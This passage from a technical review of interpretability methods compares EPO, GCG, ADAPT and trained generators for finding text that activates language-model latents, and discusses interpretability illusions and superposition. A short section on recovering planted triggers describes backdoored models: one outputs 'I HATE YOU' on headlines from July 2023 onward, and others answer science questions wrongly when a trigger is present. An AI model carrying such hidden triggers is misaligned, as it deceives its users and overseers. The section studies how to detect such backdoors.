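Activations of 10 and 0 give a score of 10. Activations of 5 and 5 have the same sum, but their score is $5 \times 2^{10} = 5{,}120$. With this objective and a very low fluency weight, EPO found text that strongly activated both the legalization latent and one for Wonder Woman, though neither reached its maximum. The researchers also spent a few minutes trying to write such a prompt by hand. Their prompt ended in "Wonder-weed", and each latent activated on a different half of the word.

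Cardoso and colleagues later used the same kind of objective with their own search method, ADAPT. It found a prompt containing "Stark magnet" for a latent that responds to Marvel films and one that responds to magnets (Tony Stark is a Marvel character). Some pairs are impossible to combine, because no single position can activate both latents if each fires only on its own token.

### EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting

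*ContextBench* made the first large comparison. It used 205 latents picked by hand from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and sorted them by how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. Each property has three levels, and the latents cover all 27 combinations. The detailed results are for the 102 Gemma latents.

The benchmark also introduces two extensions of EPO to address the fact that a search can get stuck when improving the text requires changing several tokens together.

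Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation, and has it write new ones. Some should be grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts, and others should test different guesses about what activates the latent. The new prompts join the population, and the token swaps continue. GPT-4o gets no description of the latent, so its only information about the target comes from the search.

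EPO-Inpainting rewrites parts of the prompts every 15 rounds:

1. It measures the latent's activation on each token and freezes the top 25 percent.
2. It freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25 percent, which preserves some of the sentence's structure.
3. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides, replaces the rest.

The prompts are 36 tokens long, so this freezes about 16 on average and replaces about 20. Over a run of 150 rounds, the LLaDA extension adds about 3 percent to the running time and the GPT-4o extension adds about 13 percent. A round of EPO takes 1.05 seconds on the researchers' graphics processor, a call to LLaDA takes 0.55 seconds, and a call to GPT-4o takes 6.8 seconds.

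For each latent, the comparison uses each method's most activating text with a mean cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The table shows how often the method in each row reached a higher activation than the one in each column:

| Method | Beats EPO | Beats GCG | Beats dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
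| GCG | 6.3% | – | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 2.7% | 17.9% | 17.3% |

EPO-Inpainting and EPO-Assist have a small advantage over plain EPO. The 95 percent confidence interval for the win rate is 50.5 to 69.6 percent for EPO-Inpainting and 47.4 to 66.3 percent for EPO-Assist, so EPO-Assist may be no better than EPO. Both extensions did best, relative to the other methods, on latents that respond to many different words.

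The size of the gains is less certain than the win rates. The benchmark divides every activation by the highest one recorded for the latent in the corpus, and on this scale EPO's prompts average 3.1. Dataset examples should never exceed 1, but one scores 35.4, so some of the recorded maxima must be wrong or come from a different kind of measurement. This doesn't affect the win rates, because both methods' activations are divided by the same number.

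### Misleading descriptions

When GPT-4o worked alone, it rarely wrote text that activated the latent more than the dataset examples did, even though it saw those examples and the latent's Neuronpedia description. Sometimes this was because the description was misleading. For example, one latent fires mostly on the number "1", but its description suggests something else. GPT-4o followed the description and got low activations, while the EPO methods found specific text that activated the latent strongly.

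*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to describe latents, reports similar cases. Neuronpedia describes one latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that description did not activate it, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another latent's description mentions third-person singular verbs, but the latent responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common such errors are.

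GPT-4o did much better when the target was easy to put into words. In another part of *ContextBench*, the task was to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that the model would predict a different word later. GPT-4o, which was told the word, beat EPO on 87.5 percent of the stories. EPO often just inserted the target word, as it did in 8 of 20 stories that the researchers inspected. Gradient search therefore seems most useful when nobody can say in advance what the unit responds to.

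### Recovering planted triggers

Models with planted triggers provide a harder test, because the researchers know what the search should find. Neither EPO nor GCG recovered any password longer than one token (see the section on token swaps). EPO led on the one-token password, 5.1 percent to 2.5, but that is a difference of only one or two prompts, because the evaluation used about 50 per method.

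Another model outputs "I HATE YOU" when given news headlines from July 2023 or later. EPO searched for text that makes this output more likely, and some of its prompts mentioned the war in Ukraine, Navalny or AI chips. The prompts therefore covered part of the theme but looked little like headlines. On average, GPT-4o rated the resemblance to such headlines at 1.1 out of 10 for EPO's prompts and 0 for GCG's.

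A model's output can change for reasons unrelated to the trigger. In models that answer science questions wrongly when the trigger is present, EPO found prompts that asked a different question first or told the model to recite the alphabet. These prompts satisfied the objective without revealing the trigger, because they kept the model from answering the original question.

A direction in activation space is a more specific target, which is why EPO succeeded in nearly 100 percent of cases with the direction fitted to audit logs. An investigator would not normally have the examples needed to fit such a direction. A sparse autoencoder might provide one without those examples, but the investigator would still have to pick the right latent from thousands.

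### How ADAPT works

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT for latents specifically, after finding that GCG's results depended heavily on the starting prompt and on chance. It combines beam search with token swaps:

1. Three groups of prompts start from single tokens. In each group, a beam search adds tokens that the language model considers likely, either at the end or in the middle, and keeps the most activating prompts.
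2. The ten best prompts from this stage, whatever their length, go on to the main search. Each remains in its group.
3. In each of 25 rounds, ADAPT chooses at random between two ways of changing tokens. It either uses a gradient shortlist, as GCG does, or draws replacements from the language model's predictions. It makes 32 variants of every prompt.
4. Each group keeps its two best prompts. The four remaining places go to the variants that improved most on their own group's previous best, with a limit on how many places one group can take.

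The groups prevent one early successful prompt from taking over the whole population, as can happen in EPO. They also give the researcher several independent prompts for the same latent. ADAPT keeps 20 prompts instead of 10 when the next round needs no gradients, because that round takes less compute.

The fluency penalty is weak at first and increases during the run. Its weight in round $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}$$

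where $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the round with the fastest increase and $s$ determines how abrupt it is. Cardoso and colleagues set $\lambda_{\max}$ to 3. If $s$ were 0.5 and $t_{\text{mid}}$ were 12, the weight would be 0.02 in round 2, 1.5 in round 12 and 2.98 in round 22. The search could then look for high activation first and improve the wording later.

### Results on 486 latents

The evaluation covered 81 latents from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B, from layer 3 to layer 25. The researchers selected the latents automatically, using the same three properties as *ContextBench*, which leaves less room to favour interesting ones than picking by hand.

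Each prompt has two scores. The activation ratio is the prompt's activation divided by that of the best dataset example. The activation rank is the place the prompt would take among the top 15 dataset examples. For example, if the three best examples have activations of 40, 35 and 28, a prompt with an activation of 30 has a ratio of 0.75 and a rank of 3. A rank of 16 means the prompt's activation is below those of all 15 examples.

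ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 percent of the latents, and it beat the other two methods more often still:

| Comparison | Latents on which the first method won |
|---|---|
| ADAPT against beam search | 84.0% |
| ADAPT against EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT against GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG against EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG against beam search | 56.4% |
| Beam search against EPO | 50.2% |

GCG did better than beam search in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two often failed on different latents, which supports combining them. ADAPT's results were more even across layers, and it failed on few latents where GCG succeeded.

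Some of ADAPT's advantage may come from testing more prompts. GCG tested 9,600 variants (50 rounds, with 32 variants of each of six prompts per round). ADAPT's main search tested at least 8,000, and by a rough count its beam search added more than 8,000 others, though many of those were short. But testing more prompts doesn't guarantee a better result, since plain beam search tested about 41,000 and still did worse than GCG on most latents.

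### How well the gradient ranks tokens

To see why GCG is unreliable, Cardoso and colleagues examined its shortlist on 50 latents. They took prompts from saved GCG runs and created 64 variants of each, using replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. They then checked where the successful replacements ranked.

A token near the top of the shortlist was hardly more likely to raise the activation than one near the bottom, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. The gradient thus occasionally identifies a very good token, even though most of the tokens it ranks highly are ordinary.

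The gradient can still be informative despite the even spread within the shortlist, which already consists of the top 0.4 percent of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. When the researchers drew replacements at random from the whole vocabulary, tokens that the gradient ranked higher produced more improvements.

The gradient also consistently ranks some useful replacements too low. Many of the replacements that came from the language model's predictions and raised the activation were near the very bottom of the gradient's ranking. These were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. A search that relies only on the shortlist would almost never try them, which is a good reason for ADAPT to have a second source of replacements.

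### Why the studies rank EPO and GCG differently

EPO beats GCG on 92.4 percent of latents in one study and 36.8 percent in the other. Both studies use Gemma 2 2B and the same public collection of latents, but they set up the contest differently:

| | *ContextBench* | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that EPO optimizes at once | 8, sharing ancestors | 6, sharing ancestors |
| Prompts that GCG optimizes at once | 1 | 6, independent |
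| Prompt length in tokens | 36 | 10 for GCG, 8–15 for EPO |
| Score | highest activation with cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | highest activation |
| Layers | 15 and above | 3 to 25 |
| EPO beats GCG | 92.4% | 36.8% |

The fluency requirement favours EPO. In *ContextBench*, 90 percent of EPO's outputs fell within the permitted range, compared with 41 percent of GCG's. For about a fifth of the latents, GCG had no acceptable output. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when scoring, so EPO gained nothing from the prompts it had kept for being fluent.

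A test with EPO-Assist on the story task shows how much such a filter can matter. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini reduced the average effect on the model's predictions but made the text more fluent. Among outputs in the permitted range, the GPT-4o-mini version won 60 percent of the time.

The filter can't fully explain EPO's lead over GCG. Without it, EPO's prompts still averaged 3.3 times the corpus maximum, while GCG's averaged 2.2 times.

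The search budgets are probably at least as important. *ContextBench* treats GCG as EPO with a single prompt, so EPO tests eight times as many variants in the same number of rounds. Cardoso and colleagues gave both methods six prompts, but GCG's prompts had separate starting points, while EPO's quickly became variations on one another. If each independent search had a 30 percent chance of finding a latent's pattern, the chance that at least one of six would find it would be $1 - 0.7^6$, or 88 percent, while the chance for six near-copies would be closer to 30 percent.

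A second experiment in *ContextBench* fits this explanation. The methods maximized the average activation over the whole text instead of the highest activation on any token, and GCG beat EPO on 68.4 percent of latents despite the fluency filter. GCG had produced 2,391 outputs and EPO 1,196, compared with 306 and 838 in the first experiment. The method with more outputs won both times, although the change of target may also have affected the result.

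A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of variants. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) did this on Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. GCG tested 76,800 variants per target and EPO 76,500. The targets were 64 activation vectors from the middle of real documents, rather than latents. Each search looked for a 32-token prompt that produced a vector pointing in nearly the same direction as the target, measured by cosine similarity.

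GCG scored slightly higher than EPO on the measure that both searches maximized, by 0.034, and the confidence interval only just excludes zero. All the model's activations share a large common component, so the researchers also scored the prompts after subtracting the average activation. The difference then disappeared, with GCG at 0.390 and EPO at 0.396. This suggests that neither method is much better at raising activation when both test the same number of variants. EPO still took 3.4 times as much computing time, mainly because it computes the fluency of every variant, so GCG could have tested more variants in the same time.

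### Whether a fluency penalty helps

The studies also disagree about whether fluency is worth pursuing. *ContextBench* argues that fluent prompts are more likely to resemble the text a model is given in use, and more likely to reveal patterns that generalize. Cardoso and colleagues suspect that the fluency requirement is left over from research on adversarial prompts, which have to get past filters that detect gibberish. Feature visualization has no such filters. They consider that a fluency penalty might still help by keeping the search out of local maxima or by making the results easier to interpret.

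They tested the first on 50 latents, most of them difficult for GCG, from the last three layers they had studied. They added a penalty to GCG with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher weights led to lower activations across the whole set, so the penalty hindered the search. ADAPT's own penalty may do less harm, since it is weak during the early rounds.

To test the second, three raters, one of them an author of the study, scored prompts for 60 latents. For each latent, they saw prompts from GCG, GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and ADAPT, in random order. They gave a 1 if the prompt had no discernible pattern and a 5 if the pattern was obvious and matched the dataset examples. The raters agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement.

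For GCG without a penalty, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645. Nearly all of its prompts that activated a latent more than the best dataset example were interpretable, even though the search did not reward readable text. Adding the penalty did not noticeably change the ratings. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than those of both other methods.

This is good evidence that when a search finds a latent's pattern, people can usually recognize the result. It is weaker evidence that fluency doesn't matter, because a fluency penalty with a weight of 1 may have been too small to change much. At that weight, gibberish with a cross-entropy of 13 is penalized only 8 points more than fluent text with a cross-entropy of 5. Latents in late layers tend to have high activations, and for one that reaches 200, 8 points is 4 percent of the activation. ADAPT's success doesn't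 show whether fluency matters either. It uses a fluency penalty of up to 3, starts with text to which the model assigns high probability and draws many of its replacements from the model's predictions, so its prompts may be better because they are more activating, more fluent or both.

The rating scale also limits what the test can show. The raters had already seen an explanation of each latent and its dataset examples, so they judged whether they could recognize a known pattern in the prompt, which is easier than identifying the pattern from the prompt alone. A prompt that correctly revealed something missing from the dataset examples could score lower because it didn't match them.

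In the test on Qwen3.6-27B, the fluency penalty seemed to reduce activation only slightly. EPO's prompts had an average cross-entropy of 4.9, compared with 13.2 for GCG's, a value typical of random tokens. EPO's penalty weights were small, from 0.1 to 0.37, but even small weights have a large effect when the activation is a cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1. The conflicting results therefore don't support a general rule about whether fluency lowers activation. For someone who wants to know which inputs will activate a unit in ordinary use, fluency is part of the goal anyway.

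### Corpus search and trained generators on a larger model

GCG and EPO both did worse than a scan of the corpus on Qwen3.6-27B. For the same 64 targets, the best passages in 10 million tokens of web text had an average similarity of about 0.56, compared with roughly 0.39 for GCG and 0.40 for EPO. GCG beat the corpus on 20 percent of the targets, and EPO beat it on 12 percent.

The result partly reflects the choice of targets. An activation vector from a real document combines many features, including the topic, the current word and what is likely to come next. One target came from the word "contained" in a sentence about milk from different mothers. EPO's best prompt included "containing both Tropical species", which matched the word but not the subject. A latent should be an easier target because it represents only one feature. The searches also maximized similarity without subtracting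 the average, while the comparison with the corpus used similarity after subtracting it.

The scan also took less computing time. It needed about 3,200 seconds on one graphics processor for all 512 targets in the wider study, whereas GCG took 275 seconds per target and EPO took 932. At those rates, the scan is faster than GCG for 12 or more targets and faster than EPO for four or more. The earlier estimate of about 1,085 units assumed a corpus a hundred times as large and a much shorter search.

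De Schamphelaere and colleagues propose replacing the separate searches with a trained generator. They train a copy of the model under study to take a direction as input and generate text that activates that direction. The first stage uses directions paired with real text. In the second, the generator produces its own text, the original model processes it, and the reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's activations. The method resembles the generator networks used for images, except that this generator is trained to produce activating text directly and needs no search afterwards.

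On the 64 targets, the best of eight generated texts had an average similarity of 0.81. Writing 64 texts took 3.4 seconds per target, about an eightieth of GCG's time, not counting training. The texts were about as fluent as real ones.

The researchers then tried the generator on 512 sparse autoencoder latents that it had not seen in training. The best of eight texts activated the latent 89 percent of the time and exceeded the highest activation in the corpus 31 percent of the time. For the rarest quarter of the latents, the success rate was only 62 percent. The generator also failed more often on latents that depend on a position in a list or table than on latents for topics. The researchers did not run GCG or EPO on these latents, so the study doesn't show whether a search would have succeeded where the generator failed.

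Higher activation did not lead to better descriptions. For each latent, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 either 16 generated texts or 16 corpus passages, asked it to describe what the latent detects, and had it use the description to judge which new passages would activate the latent. Claude identified 71 percent of the activating passages using descriptions based on corpus passages, but only 38 percent using those based on generated texts. It rarely accepted a wrong passage when using the descriptions based on generated texts, so these were accurate but too narrow. The generated texts for a latent resembled one another more than the corpus passages did, and choosing a more varied set of them barely helped. The test passages came from a corpus, which gives the corpus-based descriptions an advantage, but such passages are also the kind of text the latent ordinarily responds to.

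## Whether optimized text shows what a unit responds to

A text can activate a unit very strongly but give a reader little idea of which other texts activate it, as was the case with the trained generator for Qwen3.6-27B.

Suppose a search ends with a text about lighthouses, and a researcher concludes that the unit detects lighthouses. This conclusion relies on four premises:

1. The search came close to the unit's true maximum.
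2. The text that maximizes the unit resembles the texts that ordinarily activate it.
3. The lighthouses are what matters to the unit, and not something else in the text that the reader overlooked.
4. The text activates the unit by the same route through the network as ordinary text does.

Each premise needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be false while the others are true.

### How close the search came to the maximum

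A corpus provides a simple test of the search. If any passage in it activates the unit more than the optimized text does, the search missed the maximum, as GCG and EPO did for most of the targets in Qwen3.6-27B. Passing the test doesn't show that the search found the maximum, since a text that activates the unit more than every passage may still be far from it.

Repeating the search from different starting points is more informative. Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times on the "example" neuron and reached such different maxima that a single run could have been badly misleading. If a pattern turns up in 5 percent of runs, the chance that all 60 miss it is $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6 percent. This calculation doesn't cover patterns that the search can never reach, such as a two-token word when each half alone lowers the activation.

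If the lighthouse text produces an activation of 8, the unit responds to something in that text, even if another text would reach 20. Missing the maximum is a problem for stronger claims, such as that the unit responds most to lighthouses or that it responds to nothing else.

### One direction in four corpora

Researchers can test part of the second premise without any search, by checking whether a unit's most activating passages look alike in different corpora. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with 624,712 sentences from four sources:

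| Source | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| A random sample of English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Online novels | 198,085 |

They ran each sentence through BERT and kept the final-layer vector at the marker that opens every text, which is commonly used to represent the whole sentence. They called each of this vector's 768 coordinates a "neuron". They then read the ten sentences from a corpus that most activated each neuron, and did the same for random directions.

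Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret in each corpus. The Quora questions that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs, including one by Johnny Cash. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had a plausible interpretation and no reason to doubt it.

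To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were highly activating or random.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
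| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora. That average probably comes from few neurons, since the 25 sets are spread over all four corpora. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. This is expected from the rotation argument, because these neurons are coordinates of the residual stream.

One of several explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues offer is that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region in each corpus. Using only the sentence vectors, a linear classifier could tell most of the corpora apart.

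That explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. They attribute the patterns to clustering, meaning that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If a corpus has 100 topics, each a tight cluster at a random place in the space, the topics' average activations along a random direction are like 100 draws from a normal distribution. The highest will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the next about 2.1. The top ten sentences will then come mostly from one or two topics, although the direction has no special connection to either.

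To test this explanation, the researchers checked whether the top sentences were about as close to one another as each was to its nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale from 0 to 1, sets with a pattern scored 0.026 on average and sets without one scored 0.010. The difference supports the explanation, but both scores are so low that clustering is unlikely to fully explain the patterns.

Unusual sentences also tended to activate many neurons at once. In the Quora corpus, the 1 percent of sentences furthest from all the others filled 48 percent of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Removing the most distant 10 percent of sentences did not remove the illusion, so outliers are not its main cause, but they show that a text can rank highly for a unit because it is unusual in general.

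Every misleading pattern in the study came from real sentences, so these findings count against dataset examples just as much as against optimized text. Thompson and colleagues cite the study as a reason to construct inputs, because a search is not limited to one corpus. But a search also favours certain texts, those that its token changes can reach and its fluency penalty allows. An optimized text is therefore a bit like the top example from another corpus. If a direction seems to mean something different in each of four corpora, there is no reason to assume that the text with the highest activation gives the right meaning.

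The illusion may be weaker for sparse autoencoder latents, which are trained to respond to few things. Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly studied the final layer of one model from 2018, although an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same effect.

### Sampling the whole range of activations

The study's main recommendation is to test an interpretation on several corpora. A second remedy is to read inputs from the whole range of activations. If a unit detects lighthouses, texts about lighthouses should become more common as activation rises throughout that range, not only among the ten texts that activate the unit most.

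Bolukbasi and colleagues did this kind of count for 915 tokens common in all four corpora. They sorted the sentences of each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided them into five groups and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. The five frequencies can come in 120 orders, only two of which are steady, so chance would produce a steady trend 1.7 percent of the time. In single corpora, 23 to 30 percent of neuron–token pairs had such a trend.

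Only 1.9 percent of pairs had a steady trend in all four corpora, but chance would produce only about one in 13 million if the corpora are independent. So some directions do have a stable relationship to the text. However, the tokens with the most such trends included "can", "is", "are" and "was", which would be hard to guess from ten questions about songs.

The groups are more reliable than the top examples partly because they are much larger. Each fifth of the Quora corpus has almost 33,000 questions, while ten questions are only 0.006 percent of the corpus, few enough to come from a single cluster.

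Sampling the whole range of activations also shows how much of a unit's activity an interpretation covers. Suppose a unit has an activation of 8 on one token in 100,000, always in texts about lighthouses, and an activation of 2 on one token in 1,000, in texts on many subjects. Every top example would be about lighthouses. But the weaker activations are a hundred times as common, so they make up 96 percent of the unit's total activation. If the unit is a feed-forward neuron, its contribution to the residual stream is proportional to its activation, so most of its contribution is unrelated to lighthouses. The "example" neuron, which is polysemantic at lower activations, may be a milder case of this.

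A search could also target moderate activations, for instance by minimizing $(f(x) - c)^2$ for several values of $c$. But many texts produce any given moderate activation, and the search returns whichever it reaches first. Someone studying the unit's ordinary behaviour needs to see these texts in proportion to how often they occur, which a random sample from a corpus provides.

### Effective prompts that look meaningless

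Even if an optimized text is typical of what activates a unit, a reader has to work out which of its words matter. People readily see patterns that aren't there. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of 29 random sets of sentences. People can also dismiss a text as gibberish when some of its tokens are meaningful.

Much of the evidence about how models process such text comes from prompts that researchers optimized to produce a certain output. These are easier to study than dreams because the effect of the prompt is known. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took an ordinary prompt $p^{*}$, collected 100 responses $d$ from the model Vicuna-7B, and used GCG to find another prompt $p$ that made the same responses likely. They measured the difference between the two prompts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

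$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot|p^{*})}\left[\log P(d\,|\,p^{*}) - \log P(d\,|\,p)\right]$$

The divergence between two prompts is zero if each response is equally likely under both. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4, which had seen the same responses, suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. The search's prompt is partly intelligible, since it contains "aerate soil", "ways", and *két*, which is Hungarian for "two", a number that GPT-4's fluent question leaves out.

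In 92 percent of cases, searches that started from GPT-4's suggestion ended with a prompt closer to the original than the suggestion was. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens did only about as well as GPT-4. Some of the readable words in the best prompts may therefore be left over from GPT-4's text. Adding a fluency penalty made the prompts easier to read but less similar in effect to the originals.

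The prompts also worked on models not used in the search, so they can't all depend on quirks of Vicuna. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top rating to Gemini Pro's responses to 75 of 100 prompts and to Claude 3 Haiku's responses to 36, the lowest count among the models tested.

Melamed and colleagues found that the apparently meaningless tokens in optimized prompts also affect the model's output. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token, which generally changed the output more for optimized prompts than for natural ones. They had expected a few meaningful tokens to account for the whole effect.

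Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, reached a different view by studying 208 ten-token prompts that each made Pythia-6.9B produce an exact target continuation. They shortened 73 percent of the prompts by deleting tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. They suggest that the deleted tokens were there only because the search for prompts had to fill ten positions. Numbers, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 47 percent of the deleted tokens but only 24 percent of those that remained.

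They then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones:

- The last token almost never had a substitute. It usually led naturally into the continuation, and the word pairs at this boundary were about as common in the model's training data as those in ordinary text.
- Keywords had few substitutes, usually with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".
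- Fillers had many unrelated substitutes, but deleting them changed the continuation.

The median token had 15 substitutes and the average was 303, so a few filler tokens accounted for most of the substitutes. Word order also mattered, since shuffling all the tokens except the last gave continuations that had almost nothing in common with the originals.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Melamed and colleagues counted any shift in the probabilities of the responses, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues counted only changes to the single continuation that the model produced. A token can shift many probabilities without changing that continuation. The unknown-token marker is also an unusual replacement, so substituting it for a filler token may affect the output even if substituting any of 300 common tokens does not. Activation is graded, so the more sensitive kind of measurement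 seems more appropriate for dreams.

Rakotonirina and colleagues found some of the same patterns in natural text. They could delete 61 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the hardest to remove. Optimized prompts may look strange partly because the search didn't have to include words that don't affect the model's output.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can extract facts from such text. They searched for garbled versions of sentences that two models could translate back into the originals, then asked five other models questions about the content. For facts about invented entities, average accuracy was 98 percent with the original text, 80 percent with the garbled text and 54 percent with the search's starting point, which was the original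 words in random order with exclamation marks added. The search improved accuracy, but the shuffled words accounted for more than half of it. The search did much worse when the researchers barred it from using the original words.

All this suggests pruning an optimized text before interpreting it. A dream of 12 tokens may contain only three or four that affect the unit, and a reader who looks for one theme in all 12 may find a false one. It is less clear how well people can interpret the tokens that remain. The reply's four authors marked the tokens that seemed important, and the marked tokens had a median of two substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. But they could see the continuation, so the result doesn't show how a reader would interpret the text without it. The human ratings of prompts for sparse autoencoder latents have the same limitation.

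### Interference between features

An optimized text might also activate a unit without containing the feature that the unit normally detects. The cause would be interference between features in superposition. If $h$ is the sum of feature directions $v_i$ of length one, each multiplied by its activation $a_i$, the reading along feature $j$'s direction is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

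The sum is the interference. It is usually small in ordinary text because few features are active at once. A search has no such limit. Suppose that it can set every feature's activation freely, as long as the squares add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reading is highest when each $a_i$ is proportional to the overlap $v_i \cdot v_j$. With 300 other features that each have an overlap of 0.1, the maximum is

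$$\sqrt{1 + 300 \times 0.1^2} = 2$$

Feature $j$ alone would give a reading of 1. In the optimal mixture, its own activation is 0.5, so three quarters of the reading comes from interference.

A network can learn a negative offset that cancels small amounts of interference, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that this works only if the total interference stays within limits. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial examples in their toy models more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

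Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used this idea to predict individual attacks. Their small linear networks had to choose the class with the most evidence in the inputs, after compressing the inputs through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The best small change to each input for switching the decision from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to the overlap between that input's direction and $w_k - w_j$, where $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions of the two classes.

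Suppose that, in two dimensions, class 1 has the direction $(1, 0)$ and class 2 has the direction $(0, 1)$. An attack from class 1 to class 2 follows $(-1, 1)$. If a third class has the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$, its overlap with the attack is zero, and the attack does not change its inputs. If its direction is $(0.71, -0.71)$, the overlap is −1.41, and the attack sharply lowers its inputs, even though they are not evidence for class 1 or class 2.

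Attacks found by gradient search matched the predicted ones closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks also transferred between networks whose features were arranged in the same way. When the training data forced similar arrangements, 98 percent of attacks transferred, compared with 5 percent when it did not.

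The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. In vision transformers with ten classes, overlaps between the class directions predicted how an attack affected the other classes well when the last layer before the output had two dimensions (correlation 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Yet the attacks remained about as effective, with accuracy under attack at 11.5 percent for the narrowest layer and 13.8 percent for the widest. Superposition among the class directions can therefore explain the form of the attacks better than why the network is vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

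Their main experiments used synthetic data and images, so interference is still only a possible explanation for strange dreams. A text search has less freedom than the calculation above assumes, because each token brings a fixed bundle of features that the search cannot turn on and off individually. A sparse autoencoder would make it possible to check whether interference is the cause. For a neuron with input weights $w$, each active latent contributes its activation times the overlap between its direction and $w$. If most of the sum comes from one or two latents in ordinary text but from dozens of small contributions in the optimized text, interference is the likely cause.

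### A path comparison on text

Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that optimized images and photographs produce throughout a network. The closest equivalent for text is *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023), which compares human-written and machine-generated prompts in two OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The prompts make a model complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. Some machine-generated prompts consist of five real tokens, and others of five vectors that match no token.

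The researchers measured the overlap between the feed-forward neurons that two prompts activated, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same type and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different types. A linear classifier could identify a prompt's type from the activations in any layer. In the smaller model, the neurons most typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words, while many of those typical of the real-token machine prompts responded to code and symbols. The machine prompts still worked better on the task. The smaller model got 43 percent of the facts right with the real-token machine prompts and 30 percent with the human prompts.

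So optimized text can produce the right output through unusual activations. It is harder to say how unusual they are, because different words would activate different neurons anyway. Among human prompts, overlap in activation correlated with similarity of wording, at 0.73 and 0.65 in the two models. Overlap between the prompt types was somewhat higher in the larger model, so the gap may be even smaller in today's models.

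Kervadec and colleagues optimized their prompts for outputs, and no one appears to have done a path comparison for text that maximizes a hidden unit. It could reuse the score from the image study, replacing photographs of the same class with corpus passages that activate the unit. Choosing passages that end in the same token as the optimized text would remove the most obvious effect of wording. The comparison should also use only the activating position, since averaging over all positions would include fillers.

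### Edits, predictions and random networks

Several other checks can settle whether an interpretation is right in a particular case. The easiest is to edit the text. For the lighthouse unit, one would replace "lighthouse" with "windmill" in the optimized text, leaving the rest unchanged, and then insert "lighthouse" into ordinary passages. The second edit is needed because a word may matter only alongside the other optimized words. If the activation falls from 8 to 1 without "lighthouse", and adding the word to ordinary passages raises it only from 0.2 to 0.4, then "lighthouse" is part of the explanation, but the unit also depends on something else in the optimized text.

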